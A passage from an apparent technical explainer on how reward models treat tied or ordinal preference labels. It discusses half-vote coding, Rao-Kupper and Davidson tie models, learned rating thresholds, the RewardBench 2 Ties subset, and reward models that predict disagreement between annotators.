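*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) defends half-vote coding and extends it to scales with any number of options, so that "slightly better" might count as 0.75 of a vote. Its only assumption is that the labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of the population prefers reply A, 60% of annotators might vote for A and 40% declare a tie. Counting each tie as half a vote for A gives an average of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which matches the population's preference.

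Under this assumption, ties make the data less noisy. If annotators must choose, 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are 0, with a variance of 0.16. If they can declare a tie, as in the example, the labels are 1 or 0.5, with the same average but a variance of 0.06. A reward model can therefore learn the same preference from fewer judgments.

Counting a tie as half a vote for each option works only if the half-votes are right on average, and they aren't under either of the classic tie-aware models, Rao-Kupper and Davidson. With a true gap of 1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% prefer A, while half-votes give 71% under Rao-Kupper and 66% under Davidson. In the kidney study, half-votes also gave the majority patients a smaller share than forced votes did.

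Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest meeting the condition through the instructions to annotators, which would define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population thinks the first reply is better. A tie would then mean that people are evenly divided. Annotators would have to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own, so an annotator who sees no difference herself but expects most people to prefer A should no longer press "tie". This prediction may be hard if her social circle is unlike the population.

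In their experiments, a large reward model replaced the population. The researchers turned its estimated probabilities into binary labels, three-level labels with ties, or five-level labels, and trained smaller reward models on them. On RewardBench, a model with 1 billion parameters was correct on 76.7% of pairs when trained on binary labels, 80.2% with three levels, and 81.0% with five. A model with 2 billion parameters improved from 82.4% with binary labels to 85.8% with three levels, and did no better with five. These gains are substantial, but the researchers generated the labels to be right on average, and human ties may not be.

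The researchers also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768.

| Share of ties | 1-billion-parameter model | 2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed until every training pair was a tie. The data then gave the reward models no signal to score one reply above another, and their accuracy fell to chance or below. Ties affected overconfidence much more. A measure that penalises confident mistakes fell from 6.5 to 0.6 for the larger model when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

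Liu, Pan and colleagues object to the Rao-Kupper formula because developers must choose a value for θ, and because a reward model only has to rank replies, not predict ties. Recent work answers the first objection. In the second, they overlook that the choice of tie model also changes the size of the gaps between replies' scores, which affects how strongly the optimiser favours one reply over another.

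### Learning the threshold from human labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learned the threshold from the data. They trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people rated one reply against the other from −3 to +3. Their model divides the range of possible reward gaps into seven intervals, one for each rating, and learns the boundaries together with the scores. In the symmetric version, the middle interval works like the Rao-Kupper tie, with a learned boundary instead of a θ chosen by hand.

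The researchers compared this version with three common shortcuts, such as demanding a larger gap for stronger preferences. Across three language models, two datasets and two tests, the learned thresholds beat all three shortcuts in seven of twelve comparisons. On RewardBench, for example, Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer2 scored 84.3% with learned thresholds and 80.2% with the best shortcut, but Zephyr 7B scored 76.8% with learned thresholds and 80.7% with the best shortcut. The paper's description of the method as consistently competitive or superior overstates these results, although the method does avoid hand-picked numbers.

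It also made fewer mistakes than a plain Bradley-Terry model (282 instead of 433), and the average score gap in favour of the wrong reply was much smaller (0.5 instead of 3.8). Some of that difference may come from a change of scale, because the method penalises large thresholds to stop the scores from growing without limit. This could shrink all of the model's gaps, including those where it prefers the wrong reply.

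A rating of 0 in this framework means that the annotator found the replies about equal or was unsure which was better. The model treats both as evidence of a small gap between the replies. The same problem arises when "neither agree nor disagree" is scored as a 3 for a respondent who has no opinion, and learning the boundaries more precisely can't solve it.

### A test with several right answers

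Most tests of reward models contain one correct reply and one or more wrong ones, so they can't detect arbitrary preferences between good replies. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for these preferences with 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several correct answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and its scores should differ less among correct answers than between correct and wrong ones.

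Here are invented scores from two reward models:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Violet | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Brown | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both models score the three correct colours above brown. The first model also meets the second requirement, because its scores for the correct colours differ by at most 0.3 and brown scores 2.7 below the lowest of them. The second model fails it. Red scores 2.5 above violet, but violet scores only 0.5 above brown, so the score depends more on which correct answer a chatbot gives than on whether the answer is correct.

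Such differences matter because training a language model on the rewards amplifies them. In theory, training multiplies the ratio of two replies' probabilities by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards and β controls how strongly the penalty holds the language model near its starting point. With a β of 0.1, the first model's gap of 0.3 between red and violet would multiply the ratio of red to violet by about 20. Even a reward model that passes the test could therefore produce a chatbot that nearly always answers "red".

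Malik and colleagues combine the two requirements into a score out of 100. These were some of the results in 2025:

| Model | Ties | Average of all six subsets |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best average score was not the best on ties, so a reward model that is good at finding the right answer does not necessarily score several right answers alike.

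Newer results are hard to compare with these because some researchers change the test or leave it out. *VERA* (2026) evaluates AI judges that select one of several replies, so a judge cannot express that red and green are equally good. The paper warns that its Ties results are not comparable with the published ones, which use score margins. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes the Ties subset because it doesn't fit the evaluation setting.

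The test covers only the simplest kind of tie. Choosing between red and green isn't difficult and doesn't involve anyone's values. A reward model could score 100 on the test and still arbitrarily rate one of the two replies about the mother with dementia much higher than the other.

### What a gap of zero leaves out

If every annotator calls those two replies a tie, any method that learns from ties will move their reward gap towards zero. In theory, training multiplies the original ratio between the replies by exp(gap/β), which is 1 when the gap is zero, so the ratio stays the same, as Chen, Yang and colleagues point out for DPO. If the chatbot started out nine times as likely to tell users that the promise doesn't bind them as to tell them the opposite, it would still be nine times as likely after training, rather than giving each reply half the time.

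This is fine for an indifferent annotator, who doesn't mind which reply the chatbot gives, but poor for one who wanted the chatbot to treat both views equally. With a β of 0.1, the reward model would have to score the rarer reply 0.22 higher to produce an even split, even though the second annotator thinks neither reply should have an advantage.

If θ or ν is the same for all pairs, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models also have the weakness of half-votes, because ten ties and a vote of five to five both produce a gap of zero. A reward model could in principle estimate a separate θ for each pair, which would be high when everyone declares a tie and 1 when nobody does, but it would have to output this as a second number.

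Some researchers instead add a second number for each reply. Fang and colleagues train a reward model to predict a reply's average score and its spread, meaning how much the score varies between people. Let mA and mB be the averages and sA and sB the spreads. The probability that someone prefers A is then

P(A preferred) = Φ((mA − mB) / √(sA² + sB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%.

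A middling reply might have an average of 0 and a spread of 0.5, and a divisive one an average of 0 and a spread of 2. People prefer each to the other half the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives them the same score. A third reply with an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5 beats the middling reply 92% of the time but the divisive one only 69% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those rates correspond to score gaps of 2.5 and 0.8, but the gaps would have to be equal if the first two replies had the same score.

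Comparisons alone can't reveal the spreads, however. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two absolute judgments of each reply, whether it reaches a low standard and whether it reaches a high one. If the standards are −1 and 1, they separate the two replies easily:

| Reply | Reaches the low standard | Reaches the high standard |
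|---|---|---|
| Middling | 98% | 2% |
| Divisive | 69% | 31% |

A "both are bad" button supplies some of the same information, since it asks whether at least one reply reaches a minimum standard.

Spreads brought little benefit without these judgments. On HelpSteer3, a reward model with 3 billion parameters was correct on 78.7% of RewardBench pairs with spreads and 79.4% with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. Adding the absolute judgments raised accuracy to between 79.9% and 83.8%. But the judgments came from other AI models, so the gain may have come from extra information about quality. On a test of agreement with human votes, two of the three models trained this way on MultiPref scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%. The better RewardBench results are therefore weak evidence that representing disagreement helped.

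*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each reply a probability distribution over quality. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every distribution has the same fixed shape. A distribution with two peaks could represent a reply that half of people love and half hate. An average and a spread alone can't distinguish that reply from one on which opinions vary smoothly.

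Fang and colleagues tried using the spread to rank replies by a pessimistic score, such as the average minus the spread. The middling reply then scores −0.5 and the divisive one −2, so the chatbot gives the middling one. In their experiments, more pessimistic scores selected better replies, as measured by a separate reward model. For the user who asks about her mother, the highest-scoring reply under this rule might avoid saying whether the promise still binds her. People on both sides might find that acceptable, but it would not give her either side's view.
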